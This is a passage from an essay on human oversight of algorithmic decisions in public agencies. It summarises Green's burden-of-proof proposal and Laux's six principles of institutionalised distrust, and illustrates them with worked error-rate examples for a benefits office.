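Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. In the first stage, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and show that the proposed oversight works, by testing it on laypeople and then on the staff who would use it. It would also keep monitoring the oversight afterwards. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already provides a model, as city departments there need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

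Green would give an algorithm a larger role the more trustworthy it is and the less discretion the decision requires. Adding up points requires almost no discretion, so a well-tested program could do it alone. Deciding how much pain a person should put up with at a desk requires a lot, so by default he would leave that to people and involve an algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it helped them decide.

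This is a sensible division, but councillors who receive a long technical report are non-experts too. They could approve it without proper scrutiny for the same reasons a caseworker approves a recommendation. They would at least have more time, and critics of the system could tell them what the report left out.

### Institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from Green's finding that overseers are unreliable and asks how to design institutions that allow for this. He borrows the idea from democratic theory. Elections, courts and limited terms of office guard against incompetence and self-interest in people with power, which gives citizens more reason to trust their government. Similarly, the warehouse worker has more reason to trust the benefits office if it doesn't rely on every caseworker being careful.

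Laux thinks overseers can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives, whether they are auditors or handle individual decisions. He proposes six principles for limiting the damage: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

Justification requires an office to show that its overseers can do the job, ideally through tests of the kind Green recommends. Laux warns that such tests work better for safety than for fairness. People can agree on what counts as an injury, but a precise fairness score may hide a disagreement about what is fair.

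Periodical mandates mean replacing auditors at intervals so that they don't go easy on a developer to be rehired, but each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions make it harder for one careless or corrupt person to determine the outcome. They may also improve accuracy, although groups can amplify their members' mistakes. The draft AI Act required at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements, and that a third person would be needed.

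Two caseworkers can be enough, however, if the office overrides the system only when both agree. Suppose each doubts 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 3 per cent of the right ones, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both will doubt 8 of the 50 wrong recommendations and fewer than one of the 950 right ones. The office would make about 43 wrong decisions, compared with 58.5 if one caseworker could override alone. In effect, the system's recommendation counts as a third vote. The benefit would shrink if the caseworkers had learned to distrust the same harmless phrases. Every claim would also need two reviews.

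Limited competence here means that an institution's legal powers are limited, not its skill. No single body should control all oversight, and several capable bodies should be able to check each other. In a benefits office, for example, the team that bought the system shouldn't also decide whether to investigate a pattern reported by a caseworker.

Justiciability and accountability give people ways to complain, appeal and perhaps claim damages. Laux suggests considering liability for overseers who fail intentionally or negligently. That could be fair for a well-paid auditor who ignored obvious faults. But it risks the scapegoating that Green describes when the overseer is a caseworker with seven and a half minutes per claim, unless the people who set her workload are liable too.

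Transparency would require the office to publish how its oversight works and how well its overseers do in tests. A claimant told that "a member of staff reviewed your claim" could then find out whether that person spent seven minutes reading the file or ten seconds reading a summary.

Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives. He is less sure that they will make overseers more competent, and rotation could make auditors less competent. He argues from democratic theory, not from measurements of offices that have adopted the principles. The approach still suits non-experts well because it doesn't require any one person to be right about everything.

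### Checks, audits, appeals and refusal

Audits and appeals happen too late to keep the warehouse worker from losing his income, but one audit can prevent many later errors.

In the earlier example, half of the system's 50 errors were in files with handwritten notes. If caseworkers reported this and the provider made the system as accurate on handwritten files as on typed ones, errors in the next 1,000 claims would fall from 50 to about 28. That is slightly better than referring doubtful claims to a perfect physician, and it takes none of the physician's time. One caseworker might take months to notice the pattern, since she sees about three wrong recommendations a day and catches roughly one. If 20 caseworkers recorded their doubts in a shared log, an analyst might find it within a week or two.

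Appeals can correct errors that both the caseworker and the auditor missed. But Green points out that they put the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. An office that relied on appeals to measure its accuracy would also learn much more about its wrongful rejections than its wrongful awards, because nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received.

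Sometimes the office shouldn't use the system at all. Green argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm to run without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. An office that refuses the system could still change the old process by hiring more doctors or simplifying the form.

The comparison should include the oversight the office can provide. Suppose its caseworkers, with occasional help from a physician, would make 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims without the system. With the system and a physician who decides 90 per cent of referrals correctly, the office would make about 35, so the system might be worth having. If nobody is available to take referrals and the caseworker can only approve or override, the office would make between 50 and 58.5, and claimants would be better off without the system.
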